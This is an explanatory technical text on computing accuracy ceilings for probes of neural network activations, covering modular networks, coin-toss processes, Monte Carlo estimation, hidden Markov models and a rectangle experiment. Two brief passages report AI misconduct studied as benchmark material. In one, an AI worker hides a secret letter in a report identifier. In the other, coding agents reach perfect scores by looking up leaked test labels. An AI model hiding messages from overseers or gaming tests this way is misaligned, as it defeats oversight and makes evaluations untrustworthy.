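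Li's modular network, THEIA, is an example. Its Arithmetic module combines two numbers, a and b. The Order module compares the result with a third number, d, and the Set module checks whether the result belongs to a set, S. The Logic module combines their answers. Each of a, b, d and S is independently unknown with probability 0.15, and has a flag that marks whether it is unknown. Li's probe must determine whether at least one of the four flags is on.

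Suppose that k of these flags are visible to the module being probed. If any visible flag is on, the correct answer is certainly "yes". This happens with probability 1 − 0.85^k. If all the visible flags are off, the answer depends on the remaining 4 − k flags, which are all off with probability 0.85^(4−k). This is at least 0.522, so the best guess is "no". The probability that the visible flags are all off and this guess is right is

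0.85^k × 0.85^(4−k) = 0.85^4 = 0.522.

Adding the two ways of being right gives

ceiling = (1 − 0.85^k) + 0.85^4.

With no visible flags, the ceiling is 52.2%, the accuracy of always answering "no". It rises to 67.2% with one flag, 80.0% with two, 90.8% with three and 100% with all four.

Li justifies the "no" guess by the fact that each flag is on with a probability below one half. This isn't quite enough, because the guess is about whether *any* hidden flag is on. If each flag were on with probability 0.3, at least one of two hidden flags would be on 51% of the time. The best guess would then be "yes", and the formula would no longer hold. With Li's probability of 0.15, the figure is 27.75%, so the formula is correct.

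Li's appendix lists the flags visible to each module. It also gives a second version of each ceiling, calculated from the flag combinations in the 50,000 probing samples, and the accuracy of a neural network probe, averaged over five trained copies of THEIA.

| Module | Visible flags | Exact ceiling | Ceiling in the sample | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | a, b | 79.95% | 79.98% | 80.03% |
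| Order | a, b, d | 90.79% | 90.85% | 91.09% |
| Set | a, b, S | 90.79% | 90.74% | 90.77% |
| Logic | a, b, d, S | 100% | 100% | 99.76% |

The Order and Set modules run in parallel, although the arrangement of the rows could suggest that the network loses a little information between them. Each receives the output of the Arithmetic module and one additional flag, so neither can lose information that the other has gained.

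The 91.1% after the Order module exceeds the 90.8% ceiling, and Li treats the excess as small but persistent. Li used 60% of the samples to train the probe, 20% to choose when to stop training and the remaining 10,000 to test it. For a classifier with a true accuracy of 90.8%, the standard error on 10,000 inputs is

√(0.908 × 0.092 / 10,000) = 0.0029,

or 0.29 percentage points. The excess of 0.30 points is about one standard error. A deviation at least this large, in either direction, would occur in roughly 30% of samples.

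The 0.32-point difference between Order and Set is also within sampling error. An optimal probe after the Order module is wrong only when S is the sole unknown, and one after the Set module is wrong only when d is the sole unknown. The two probes therefore never err on the same input, so the standard error of the difference is √(0.184 / 10,000), or 0.43 points.

Averaging over five copies of THEIA does not remove this sampling error, because Li probed them all on the same 50,000 samples. The scores after the Order module vary little between copies (standard deviation at most 0.01 points), but this does not show how well the test inputs represent the process. An earlier split of the same samples into training and test data gave 91.06%, which is not independent confirmation either.

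Li also suggests that training may have leaked information about S into the Order module. But the generator draws the flag for S independently of everything this module receives, so training could not help it guess the flag for a new input. A simple check would be to count the test inputs on which S is the only unknown. The expected count is about 921 out of 10,000. If the test set contained only 891, the optimal rule would score 91.09% on it.

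With all four flags visible, the optimal rule makes no mistakes on any sample, so sampling error can't account for the 0.24-point shortfall after the Logic module. Li attributes the shortfall to the probe's imperfect approximation of the rule.

These ceilings also depend on the natural frequency of "yes" answers, which is 47.8%. If Li had balanced the two answers, the ceiling would have been 79.0% after the Arithmetic module and 90.4% after Order and Set. A probe tested on the original data would then have appeared to exceed every ceiling before the Logic module.

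The same activations have different ceilings for other labels. Li also probed THEIA for the final answer to each problem (true, false or unknown) and compared the scores with a reference accuracy of 73.4%, which is the accuracy of an observer who knows whether the answer is "unknown" and guesses "true" whenever it is not. This reference is not a ceiling, because the numbers in a problem can provide evidence about whether the answer is true or false. A probe on the input embeddings of a transformer trained on the same task exceeded it, scoring 75.0%. Computing the ceiling for the final answer would require all the values that each module receives, not just the flags.

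### Choosing the difficulty of the task

The experimenter can usually make the task harder or easier by changing the length of the inputs or the probabilities of the process. If the ceiling is close to chance, even a perfect probe will score only slightly better than guessing. With heads probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, the ceiling for five tosses is 51.9%. On 10,000 test strings, a 95% confidence interval extends about one percentage point on either side of the probe's score, which is about half the gap between the ceiling and chance.

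THEIA is an extreme example. Only its Logic module receives the logical operator, which is one of five. Probes for the operator scored 19.9% after the Arithmetic module, 19.8% after Order and 20.2% after Set, where the ceiling is chance, 20%. As Li notes, this is a useful check that the operator did not reach those modules by another route. But it is not evidence of how well they preserve their inputs, because any network with the same connections would give this result. After the Logic module, the ceiling is 100% and the probe scored 88.4%, so it did not recover the operator completely.

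When the ceiling is close to 100%, very different networks can also have similar probe accuracies. With 25 tosses of the original coins, the ceiling is 98.3%, and a network that ignored ten of the tosses could still support a probe accuracy of 95.0%, a loss of 3.3 points. If the heads probabilities were 0.6 and 0.4, the ceiling would be 84.6% and a network that ignored ten tosses could support 78.7%, a loss of 5.9 points.

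It helps to calculate how accurate a probe would be if the network used a simple shortcut. For example, if the network stores only the last toss, a probe can reach 70% accuracy with the original coins. With two tosses, this equals the ceiling, so comparing the probe's accuracy with the ceiling cannot reveal that the network has discarded the first toss. With five tosses, the shortcut's accuracy is 13.7 points below the ceiling.

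The gap between a shortcut's accuracy and the ceiling matters more than the gap between chance and the ceiling. In Othello, where the ceiling is 100%, Garg found that a classifier could label squares with 80% accuracy by knowing which player placed each disc, without working out which discs were later flipped. A published linear probe for black, white and empty squares scored 74%. The same problem affected probes that read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a language model's activations. These probes scored 94% to 98%, but a classifier using only short word sequences from the conversations scored 92% to 98%. The role-played users had revealed these attributes in their text, so the probes' accuracy could provide little evidence that the model had inferred anything more.

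Garg gives two reasons why the gap between the shortcut and the ceiling can disappear. The input may contain too little evidence about the hidden quantity, which lowers the ceiling toward the shortcut, or the label may hardly depend on the hidden quantity, which raises the shortcut toward the ceiling. In a simulation of gene activity, Garg varied these two factors independently and found a large gap only when the evidence was good and the label depended strongly on the hidden quantity.

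Changing the input length does not help if the shortcut contains the same information as the label. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* tested whether language models represent the posterior over hidden states or only next-token probabilities. In the three-state Mess3 process, each is a linear function of the other, so a linear probe cannot tell them apart at any sequence length. Answering the question therefore required other processes. Across 40 hidden Markov models, the probes' advantage in predicting the posterior was larger where the theory predicted a larger difference between the two.

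## Computing the ceiling for a fixed hidden source

In the two-coin example, the label stays the same for the whole string. The ceiling for a fixed label is Σ_x max_k π_k p(x|k), which sometimes reduces to a short formula. If it doesn't, a computer can add up the terms when there are few enough inputs or many of them share the same posterior. Otherwise, one can estimate the ceiling by sampling inputs from the process and averaging their largest posteriors. A hidden state that changes from token to token needs a recursive calculation instead.

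### Closed formulas

The ceiling has a formula when the optimal rule is simple and its errors have a known distribution. Suppose two equally frequent labels produce normally distributed measurements with the same standard deviation σ and means a distance D apart. The optimal rule picks the label with the nearer mean, so it is right with probability Φ(D/(2σ)), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. If D equals σ, the ceiling is 69.1%. Averaging four independent measurements halves the standard deviation, which raises the ceiling to Φ(1) = 84.1%.

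One of the three simulated domains in *ProbabilityBench* has a closed formula even though it has too many inputs to list. In this domain, an AI worker files a report under a 16-letter identifier, and the label is whether the worker used the identifier to leak a secret letter. With probability one half, the worker puts the secret letter at a position that depends on the report type. All the other letters are random. The classifier receives the report type, the identifier and a range of m letters that includes the secret one.

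There are about 4 × 10²² possible identifiers, but 15 of the 16 letters are equally probable under both labels and cancel from the posterior. If the worker leaked the secret, the letter at the crucial position is certain to lie in the given range. If not, it lies there with probability m/26. When the letter is in the range, the posterior probability of a leak is therefore

1 / (1 + m/26) = 26 / (26 + m),

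and otherwise it is zero. The first value is always above one half, so the optimal rule answers "leak" whenever the letter is in the range. It is wrong only when a random letter lands there by accident, which has probability ½ × m/26. If the classifier knows the exact secret letter, m is 1 and the ceiling is 98.1%. With ranges of four letters the ceiling is 92.6%, and with ranges of eight it is 85.5%. These two figures are averages that include a final range of two letters, because 26 is not a multiple of four or eight.

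Language models receive these cases as written memos. *ProbabilityBench* shows that the class probabilities carry over to the text if the text adds no evidence about the label beyond the visible attributes and a reader can recover every visible attribute from it. Templates with a fixed phrase for each attribute value satisfy both conditions. The first condition alone makes the ceiling a valid upper limit for a probe on the model's activations. The second ensures that some classifier of the text can reach that limit.

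### Enumerating inputs or counts

For short strings, a computer can calculate the likelihood of every input under every label and add up the largest products. With 25 coin tosses, this means going through 33.6 million strings. But one can again group the strings by their number of heads, because the head count is a sufficient statistic, a summary that preserves all the evidence about the label. This leaves 26 terms:

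ceiling = ½ Σ_h C(n, h) max(0.7^h 0.3^(n−h), 0.3^h 0.7^(n−h)),

where C(n, h) is the number of n-toss strings with h heads.

The same shortcut works for sources that draw each token independently from a larger vocabulary, because the posterior depends only on how often each token appears. With a vocabulary of four tokens, there are about 1.1 trillion strings of length 20 but only 1,771 possible sets of counts.

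Dean, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Query Optimization*, consider a user who asks several language models the same question repeatedly and infers the correct label from their answers. They say the exact error rate is infeasible to compute in general, because the number of possible answer sequences grows exponentially with the number of queries. They also assume that the answers are independent given the label, so using counts of each model's answers would help here too. If three models each give ten yes-or-no answers, there are about a billion answer sequences but only 11³ = 1,331 sets of counts.

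One can also enumerate the hidden causes of an input. In the peer-review domain of *ProbabilityBench*, whether a paper is accepted depends on its type (one of three), eight quality factors with three levels each, and a random adjustment with 11 possible values. This gives 3 × 3⁸ × 11 = 216,513 combinations. The posterior probability of acceptance for a given memo is the total probability of the combinations that would produce the memo and lead to acceptance, divided by the total probability of all combinations that would produce the memo. Factors that the memo doesn't mention need no special treatment, because the sums already include all their possible values.

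Enumeration should use the probabilities of the process, not the frequencies in a sample. For the sample-based ceilings in THEIA, Li took the most common label for each pattern of visible flags among 50,000 samples. This is safe with at most 16 patterns. But in a sample of 10,000 strings of 25 tosses from coins with heads probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, almost every string would appear only once, so its only label would count as the most common. The estimated ceiling would be nearly 100%, while the true ceiling is 54.0%.

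Other estimates from labeled data can err in the opposite direction. *ProbabilityBench* tested two methods that estimate the Bayes error from how often neighboring inputs have different labels. In peer review and credit risk, the estimates often remained too high even with 4,000 samples. Overestimating the Bayes error makes the ceiling too low, so a good probe could appear to exceed it.

### Monte Carlo sampling

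When there are too many inputs and no convenient summary, one can estimate the ceiling by sampling. This requires only a way to draw inputs from the process and a way to calculate their likelihoods:

1. Draw a label from the prior, then draw an input x from the process for that label.
2. For every label k, calculate log π_k + log p(x|k).
3. Subtract the largest of these values from all of them, exponentiate the results and divide each by their sum. This gives the posteriors.
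4. Record the largest posterior.
5. Repeat N times and average the recorded values.

The logarithms are necessary because the likelihood of a long input is tiny. For a typical string of 2,000 tosses, even the likelihood under the correct coin is around 10⁻⁵³¹, which rounds to zero in double precision. Both likelihoods would then be zero, and the posterior would be undefined. Subtracting the largest logarithm before exponentiating ensures that at least one of the exponentials equals 1.

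Instead of recording the largest posterior, one could check whether the most probable label is the one drawn in step 1 and record a 1 or a 0. This has the same average but adds unnecessary noise. For heads-heads-tails, the largest posterior is 0.70 every time, whereas the check gives 1 in 70% of cases and 0 in the rest. If M is the largest posterior, the variance of the ones and zeros is

Var(M) + E[M(1 − M)].

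The first term comes from the mixture of easy and hard inputs, and the second from the randomness of the label for a given input. Averaging M removes the second term.

The standard error of the average is s/√N, where s is the standard deviation of the recorded values. For five tosses, s is 0.123 for the largest posterior, M, and 0.369 for the ones and zeros. With 10,000 strings, the standard errors are 0.12 and 0.37 percentage points, so counting correct guesses would take about nine times as many strings to reach the same precision. With two labels, M is between 0.5 and 1, so its standard deviation is at most 0.25. A sample of 62,500 inputs therefore guarantees a standard error of at most 0.1 percentage points, however complicated the process is.

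Counting correct guesses is still useful as a check on the code. Both averages converge to the ceiling if the posteriors are exact, so if the averages differ by more than sampling error, the likelihoods in step 2 don't match the process that generated the inputs.

### Expected and realized accuracy

The same choice arises when scoring a probe. *ProbabilityBench* distinguishes realized accuracy, the fraction of sampled labels that a classifier gets right, from expected accuracy, the average posterior probability of the labels it guesses. Under expected accuracy, a probe that answers "A" to heads-heads-tails gets 0.70 for that guess, whichever coin the experimenter tossed.

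A probe's expected accuracy can't exceed the ceiling if both are averages over the same inputs, but its measured accuracy on a finite sample can. An optimal probe tested on 1,000 five-toss strings would have a standard error of 1.2 percentage points, so it would score above 84.9% in roughly one sample out of six. Given those strings, its expected accuracy would equal the average of each string's largest posterior.

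The difference can be much larger if the test labels leak. In one experiment, coding agents wrote programs to predict the outcomes in *ProbabilityBench*, and some agents had access to the labeled test set. Programs from those agents could reach a realized accuracy of 100%, often by looking up answers or applying memorized corrections. The same predictions had an average accuracy below the ceiling when scored against the exact class probabilities.

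Expected accuracy is therefore the less noisy measure of how close a probe's guesses are to optimal, but it cannot reveal a leak. If the label has reached the activations by a route other than the visible inputs, only realized accuracy will rise above the ceiling. A researcher who saves the probe's guesses and the exact posteriors can calculate both.

### Unknown parameters

Often the label doesn't fix all the probabilities of the process. Suppose that one label stands for a fair coin and the other for a random coin, whose heads probability is a new random number between 0 and 1 for every string. The heads probability of the random coin is a nuisance parameter, an unknown quantity that affects the input but is not part of the label. To get the likelihood under the random coin, one must average over all values of this parameter, weighted by their prior probabilities. For a string with h heads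 in n tosses, the integral is

∫ θ^h (1 − θ)^(n−h) dθ = h! (n − h)! / (n + 1)!,

where θ runs from 0 to 1.

With five tosses, this gives every head count from 0 to 5 a probability of 1/6 under the random coin. Under the fair coin, two heads and three heads each have probability 0.3125, and every other count has a probability below 1/6. The optimal rule is therefore to answer "fair" after two or three heads and "random" otherwise. The ceiling is ½ (0.625 + 4/6) = 64.6%.

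Estimating the heads probability from the string and using the estimate in the likelihood gives the wrong ceiling. After four heads in five tosses, for example, the estimate is 0.8. A string is always at least as likely under its fitted value as under 0.5, and with five tosses it is always more likely. A classifier that used the fitted likelihood would therefore answer "random" every time and be right on only half of the strings. The average of its largest "posteriors" would be 67.7%, three points above the true ceiling, but counting its correct guesses would reveal the error.

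For a larger vocabulary, the usual prior over token frequencies is the Dirichlet distribution, which has one positive parameter α_v per token v. Larger parameters make the frequencies vary less from sequence to sequence. If n_v is the number of times that token v appears in a sequence of n tokens, and α is the sum of all α_v, the likelihood is

p(x|k) = Γ(α) / Γ(n + α) × Π_v Γ(n_v + α_v) / Γ(α_v),

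with the parameters α_v that belong to label k. The gamma function Γ extends the factorial to numbers that are not whole, and Γ(m) = (m − 1)! for positive whole numbers. With two tokens and both parameters equal to 1, this is the formula for the random coin. The likelihood still depends only on the counts, so enumeration remains possible for small vocabularies.

The unknown quantity can also be a position. *Synthetic Data Reveals Generalization Gaps in Correlated Multiple Instance Learning* (2025) studies the classification of "bags", groups of measurements that share one label. In a negative bag, all measurements come from the same normal distribution. A positive bag contains a run of consecutive relevant measurements, and the classifier is not given the run's starting position. The optimal classifier adds up the likelihoods for all possible starting positions, weighted by their probabilities.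 Using only the best-fitting position would repeat the mistake with the random coin, because some stretch of a negative bag will usually look a little like the relevant run.

All this assumes that the process draws a new value of the parameter for each input. If it draws one value and keeps it for the whole dataset, the network can learn that value during training. The ceiling should then be computed from the actual value, since averaging over possible values could make the ceiling too low.

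If the integral has no formula, one can estimate it by drawing many parameter values for each label and averaging the resulting likelihoods. Errors in these averages tend to raise the estimated ceiling, because step 4 selects the largest posterior and so favors labels whose likelihood came out too high. Counting correct guesses avoids this problem, because guesses based on approximate posteriors still come from a real classifier, whose true accuracy can't exceed the ceiling. If the average largest posterior is close to the fraction of correct guesses, the approximation is good enough.

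### Ties and bounds for long sequences

The way ties are broken doesn't affect the ceiling, but it does affect the accuracy for each label. With four tosses, a program that always answers "A" on a tie (two heads and two tails) is right on 91.6% of the strings from coin A and 65.2% of those from coin B. The average is still the 78.4% ceiling. But if the program counts every tie as an error, it will report 65.2% for both coins.

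Counting ties as errors is acceptable when the aim is an upper bound on the error rate, which is often enough for long sequences with a ceiling close to 100%. The most common is the Chernoff bound. It relies on the fact that the smaller of two positive numbers a and b is at most a^(1−s) b^s for any s between 0 and 1. Applying this to the two likelihoods of each input gives, for n independent tokens and two equally frequent labels,

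error ≤ ½ M(s)^n, where M(s) = Σ_v p(v|A)^(1−s) p(v|B)^s.

Every s gives a valid bound, and the s with the smallest M(s) gives the tightest one. For the two coins this is s = ½, where M(s) = 2√(0.7 × 0.3) ≈ 0.917. With 100 tosses, the bound on the error rate is 0.008% and the exact rate is 0.0016%, so for most purposes the ceiling is 100%. The bound is less useful for short strings. With 25 tosses it is 5.7% and the exact rate is 1.7%, and with five tosses it is 32.3% and the exact rate is 16.3%. Dean and colleagues prove that bounds of this kind have the correct exponential rate but overstate the error by a factor that grows roughly with the square root of the number of informative observations.

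With more than two labels, a classifier can only be wrong if some other label is at least as probable as the true one. Dean and colleagues therefore add up the bounds for all the competing labels. Papageorgiou, Nomula and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental limits of distributed multiclass classification from simple binary decisions*, apply the same approach to K labels that each have their own random string of N binary symbols. If noise flips each symbol with probability p, the error rate is at most

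(K − 1) (½ + √(p(1 − p)))^N.

For 1,000 labels and a flip probability of 10%, 52 symbols are enough to guarantee a ceiling of at least 99%, averaged over the random choice of strings. An experimenter can use a bound like this to choose the input length before generating any data.

### The rectangle experiment

In one probing experiment, Zhang and colleagues used rectangles as the hypotheses. For each sequence, they picked a rectangle at random and drew points uniformly from inside it. Its corners had whole-number coordinates from 0 to 7, so there were 28 ways to choose the left and right edges and 28 ways to choose the top and bottom, which gives 784 equally frequent rectangles.

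Their transformer had three layers, eight attention heads and 128-dimensional activations. They trained it on 20,000 sequences to predict each point from the ones before. They then trained a linear probe with a softmax output to predict the posterior over the 784 rectangles from the activation at the last point, using 19,000 other sequences for training and 1,000 more for testing. In the 2024 version of the paper, the probe's accuracy averaged over ten random seeds was 87.3% for sequences of 20 points and 99.5% for sequences of 50.

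The ceilings below are new calculations based on the paper's description of the task. Inside a rectangle of area a, each point has probability density 1/a, so n points have likelihood a^(−n) if they all lie inside the rectangle and zero otherwise. The maximum-likelihood answer is therefore the smallest rectangle, out of the 784, that contains all the points. There are no ties, because every other rectangle that contains the points also contains this one.

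This answer is right if the points reach the outermost unit on all four sides of the true rectangle. Consider the horizontal axis, and let the rectangle be w units wide. A point misses the leftmost unit with probability 1 − 1/w, so all n points miss it with probability (1 − 1/w)^n. The same holds for the rightmost unit. Adding these two probabilities counts the cases where the points miss both units twice, so one has to subtract (1 − 2/w)^n. For w ≥ 2, the probability of identifying both edges is therefore

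1 − 2(1 − 1/w)^n + (1 − 2/w)^n.

For w = 1 it is 1, because the points can't miss the only unit.

| Width | Intervals | Both edges right, 20 points | Both edges right, 50 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 6 | >99.99% | >99.99% |
| 3 | 5 | 99.94% | >99.99% |
| 4 | 4 | 99.37% | >99.99% |
| 5 | 3 | 97.70% | >99.99% |
| 6 | 2 | 94.81% | 99.98% |
| 7 | 1 | 90.96% | 99.91% |

The average over the 28 intervals is 98.96% for 20 points and 99.995% for 50. The horizontal and vertical coordinates are independent, and every horizontal interval occurs with every vertical one, so the ceiling is the square of this average, which is 97.9% for 20 points and 99.99% for 50. The probe was therefore 10.6 percentage points below the ceiling with 20 points and 0.5 percentage points below it with 50.

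Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment on a grid with unequal spacing, where the seven units on each side alternate between lengths of 0.4 and 0.16. The probe's accuracy fell to 66% for 20 points and 88.5% for 50. Some of this drop is unavoidable, because the points are more likely to miss a narrow unit at the edge of a rectangle. For an interval of total length L whose first and last units have lengths a and b, the probability of identifying both edges becomes

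1 − (1 − a/L)^n − (1 − b/L)^n + (1 − (a + b)/L)^n.

For example, an interval of six units has a length of 1.68 and a narrow unit, 0.16 long, at one end. All 20 points miss that unit with probability (1 − 0.16/1.68)^20 = 13.5%. On the equal grid, the probability of missing the unit at one end of a six-unit interval is 2.6%.

If each side begins with a wide unit, averaging over the 28 intervals and squaring gives these results:

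| Grid | Points | Ceiling | Probe accuracy | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 20 | 97.9% | 87.3% | 10.6 |
| Equal | 50 | 99.99% | 99.5% | 0.5 |
| Unequal | 20 | 95.3% | 66% | 29.3 |
| Unequal | 50 | 99.9% | 88.5% | 11.4 |

With 20 points, the change of grid lowered the ceiling by 2.6 percentage points and the probe's accuracy by 21.3, so lost information explains only about an eighth of the drop. If each side begins with a narrow unit, there are more narrow edges to miss and the ceiling is 92.4%, but lost information still explains only about a quarter of the drop. With 50 points, the ceiling falls by at most 0.3 percentage points in either arrangement, while the probe's accuracy falls by 11.0. Zhang and colleagues say that the probe's accuracy decreases as the task gets harder. The unequal grid is therefore harder mainly for the network or the probe, because the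 points still identify the rectangle almost as well as before.

The comparison assumes that the probe was scored against the true rectangle. Zhang and colleagues write that the probe finds "the true hypothesis" with high accuracy, which supports this assumption. But the probe was trained to predict the posterior, so the reported accuracy could instead be how often it agrees with the posterior's top choice. They appear to have used this measure in an experiment with four-state hidden Markov models, where they report 90.8% accuracy for the next hidden state before its token is visible. They drew the transition probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution with all parameters equal to 0.5, which gives the most probable next state an average probability of about 62%, so a classifier could hardly predict the actual next state 90.8% of the time.

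If the rectangle scores also measure agreement with the top choice, the ceiling is 100% on both grids, and lost information explains none of the drop. The choice of label can't change the scores by much. With 20 points on the equal grid, the top choice differs from the true rectangle in 2.1% of sequences, so the probe's accuracies on the two labels can differ by at most 2.1 percentage points. On the unequal grid, the limit is 4.7 percentage points if the wide unit comes first and 7.6 if the narrow unit does.

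## Computing the ceiling for hidden states in sequences and trees

When one coin produces a whole string, every toss is equally good evidence, and the ceiling approaches 100% as the string gets longer. If the hidden quantity can change, older symbols become less informative about its current state, and the ceiling may level off well below 100%. The posterior is also harder to calculate, because the number of possible histories of the hidden quantity grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. In a hidden Markov model, the forward algorithm avoids listing these histories by updating the posterior one symbol at a time. Belief propagation extends the method to trees.

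### The forward algorithm

Suppose a hidden Markov model has two states, A and B, which are equally likely at the start. At each step, the current state emits a symbol, a or b, that matches the state with probability 0.8. The state then switches with probability 0.1. The label is the state that emitted the latest symbol.

Write α_t(s) for the posterior probability of state s after t symbols. To get it from the previous posterior, the forward algorithm takes three steps:

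1. Predict the new state, by multiplying the old posterior by the transition probabilities and adding up the ways of reaching each state.
2. Multiply each prediction by the emission probability, the chance that this state emits the symbol just observed.
3. Normalise, by dividing the results by their sum.

In one line,

α_t(s) = p(x_t|s) Σ_r P(s|r) α_{t−1}(r) / c_t,

where r runs over the possible previous states and c_t is the sum from step 3. For the first symbol, the initial probabilities take the place of the prediction.

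If the first symbol is a, the posterior is 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. The predicted probability for the second state is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 for A and 0.26 for B. If the second symbol is also a, step 2 gives 0.592 for A and 0.052 for B, and normalising gives A a posterior of 0.919. If the second symbol is b, step 2 gives 0.148 for A and 0.208 for B, so B becomes the better guess, with a posterior of 0.584.

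The ceiling is the sum of the larger products from step 2, before normalising. After two symbols, it is 0.592 + 0.208 = 80%. Strings that begin with b give the same result with the letters swapped. The ceiling after one symbol is also 80%, so the second symbol doesn't raise it, just as the second toss of a coin doesn't. In either case, the best guess is the state that matches the latest symbol.

The third symbol does help. The table gives the joint probability of each continuation and each final state when the first symbol is a.

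| String | Final state A | Final state B | Best guess | Posterior of best guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aaa | 0.4304 | 0.0212 | A | 0.953 |
| aab | 0.1076 | 0.0848 | A | 0.559 |
| aba | 0.1232 | 0.0404 | A | 0.753 |
| abb | 0.0308 | 0.1616 | B | 0.840 |

The larger numbers add up to 0.8228, so the ceiling is about 82.3%. The whole gain comes from aab, where two a's outweigh one later b. With four symbols the ceiling is 82.8%, and with five or six it is 83.1%. If the state never switched, the ceiling would be 89.6% after three symbols and keep rising towards 100%.

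For long sequences, one can estimate the ceiling at each position by sampling sequences from the process, running the forward algorithm on each, and averaging the largest posterior at that position across samples. One pass through a sequence gives the posteriors for all its positions. The forward algorithm avoids enumerating every possible state history, of which a four-state model has 4^500 over 500 symbols. Its work per symbol grows with the square of the number of states.

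Each sum c_t is the probability of the t-th symbol given the symbols before it, so the product of these sums is the likelihood of the whole sequence. If the label identifies which of several hidden Markov models produced the sequence, running the forward algorithm once per model gives the likelihoods needed to compute the ceiling.

### Filtering, smoothing and the most probable path

The forward algorithm performs filtering, inferring the current state from the symbols so far. Smoothing also uses later symbols. In a sequence of three states, the first symbol matches the middle state with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, the second with probability 0.8 and the third with probability 0.74. For the string bab, the likelihood is 0.26 × 0.8 × 0.26 = 0.054 if the middle state is A and 0.74 × 0.2 × 0.74 = 0.110 if it is B. The two neighbouring symbols therefore outweigh the middle state's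 own symbol. Choosing the state with the larger likelihood for each of the eight strings gives a ceiling of 85.5%, compared with 80% for filtering at the same position.

The 80% ceiling applies to a causal language model, and the 85.5% ceiling applies to a network with attention in both directions. Computing the causal model's ceiling with a smoothing routine would overstate the gap between the probe's accuracy and the ceiling by 5.5 percentage points.

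Using the most probable sequence of states from the Viterbi algorithm can also give the wrong ceiling. After the string ab, the histories AA and BB are equally probable, each with a joint probability of 0.144 given that the first symbol is a. But B is the more probable final state, because the history AB adds another 0.064 and BA only 0.004. A program that always breaks ties in favour of A will guess the final state correctly for 41.6% of occurrences of ab, instead of 58.4%. The same rule gives the better guess after ba, so over all two-symbol strings the program is right 77% of the time, three points below the ceiling.

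The same problem affects predictions of the next symbol. After ab, the probability of another b is 54%, but someone who relied on the path AA would predict a. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Learn Hidden Markov Models In-context*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2025) took the accuracy of the Viterbi algorithm with the true parameters as the theoretical optimum. They tested Qwen and Llama language models on 234 hidden Markov settings, with 4,096 sequences of 2,048 symbols for each. The models' accuracy approached the Viterbi accuracy most reliably when the process was fairly predictable and the influence of its past states faded quickly. Predictions from a single best path can fall below the real ceiling, so matching their accuracy isn't enough to show that a model predicts optimally. A 2026 study with several of the same researchers, *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, uses the forward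 algorithm as its reference instead.

### What a next-token model has reason to keep

The ceiling depends on what the input reveals, but a network may have no use for all of it. Zhang and colleagues approach this through predictive sufficient statistics. A summary s of the tokens so far is predictively sufficient if it gives the same forecast as the tokens themselves:

p(x_{n+1} | x_1, …, x_n) = p(x_{n+1} | s(x_1, …, x_n)).

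In a hidden Markov model, the forecast is an average of the emission probabilities, weighted by the posterior for the next state:

p(x_{n+1} | x_1, …, x_n) = Σ_z p(x_{n+1} | z) P(z | x_1, …, x_n).

The posterior for the next state is therefore predictively sufficient, so a network that computes it can discard the order and identity of the earlier tokens without making worse predictions. The network doesn't have to discard this information, because the full input is also sufficient.

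The two-state model shows how far probe accuracy can fall below the ceiling. Suppose the state switched with probability 0.5 instead of 0.1. The latest symbol would still identify the current state 80% of the time, so the ceiling for a probe would be 80%. But the next state would be equally likely to be either one, whatever came before, so keeping the latest symbol would not help a model trained only to predict the next one. A probe at chance would then mean that the network had dropped information it did not need for its task.

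Zhang and colleagues tested for this kind of forgetting with sequences of normally distributed numbers, whose mean and precision changed from sequence to sequence. A probe on a transformer's activation at the tenth number could recover that number and the mean and standard deviation of the first ten, but its estimates of the other nine numbers were noisy. All ten numbers are in the input, so exact recovery was possible in principle. The mean and standard deviation are enough to forecast the next number, so the individual earlier values add nothing.

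### Probes on a four-state hidden Markov model

The same researchers then trained transformers on sequences of 500 tokens from hidden Markov models with four states and 64 symbols. For each of ten random seeds, they used 10,000 sequences to train the network, 3,000 to train the probes and 1,000 to test them. They probed for three quantities related to state n+1, using activations from just before and just after the network received that state's token. These are the average accuracies in the easier of two settings, where the states' emission probabilities differ more.

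| Target for state n+1 | Activations after token n | Activations after token n+1 |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior given tokens 1 to n | 90.8% | 66.6% |
| Posterior given tokens 1 to n+1 | 53.2% | 86.5% |
| State on the Viterbi path | 59.8% | 80.8% |

The highest score, 90.8%, is for the predictively sufficient statistic at the position where the network needs it. Scores for the related targets range from 53% to 87%, but the six scores don't all have the same ceiling.

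Accuracy here appears to mean agreement with the posterior's most probable state. Both posteriors are exact functions of the tokens, so the ceiling is 100% whenever the activations depend on all the tokens used to compute the posterior. The 90.8%, 66.6% and 86.5% accuracies all have this ceiling. The 80.8% accuracy also has a ceiling of 100% if the Viterbi path ends at token n+1. However, the paper's description suggests that the path is computed from the whole sequence, in which case the ceiling may be lower.

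The probe accuracies of 53.2% and 59.8% have ceilings below 100% because their targets depend on a token that the network has not yet received. In the two-state model, the most probable state after two symbols is always the one that matches the second symbol. After a single a, the second symbol is another a with probability 0.644, so a probe that has only the first symbol can predict the most probable state after the second at most 64.4% of the time. At least part of the drop from 90.8% to 53.2% must come from the missing token, so the drop is weak evidence that the network selects what it represents.

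The 66.6% is better evidence. The activation after token n+1 depends on every token needed to reconstruct the old forecast for state n+1, yet the probe recovers that forecast much less well than it did one position earlier. To forecast the next token at the new position, the network needs the posterior for state n+2 and no longer needs the old forecast.

The 86.5% is relatively high because the posterior for a state and the forecast for the next state are closely related. In the two-state model, the forecast for A is 0.1 + 0.8 × the current posterior for A. A linear probe can invert this formula to recover the posterior, but this makes any error in the forecast 1.25 times larger. If the switching probability were 0.5, the factor of 0.8 would be zero and the probe could recover nothing about the posterior.

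The results varied a lot between seeds, especially where the activation and the target were based on different tokens. The standard deviation was 5.5 points for the 90.8% result and 20.9 points for the 66.6% result. Zhang and colleagues attribute this variation to the transition probabilities. In the harder setting, accuracy for the next-state posterior was almost unchanged at 90.4%, while accuracy for the posterior that includes token n+1 fell from 86.5% to 82.2%.

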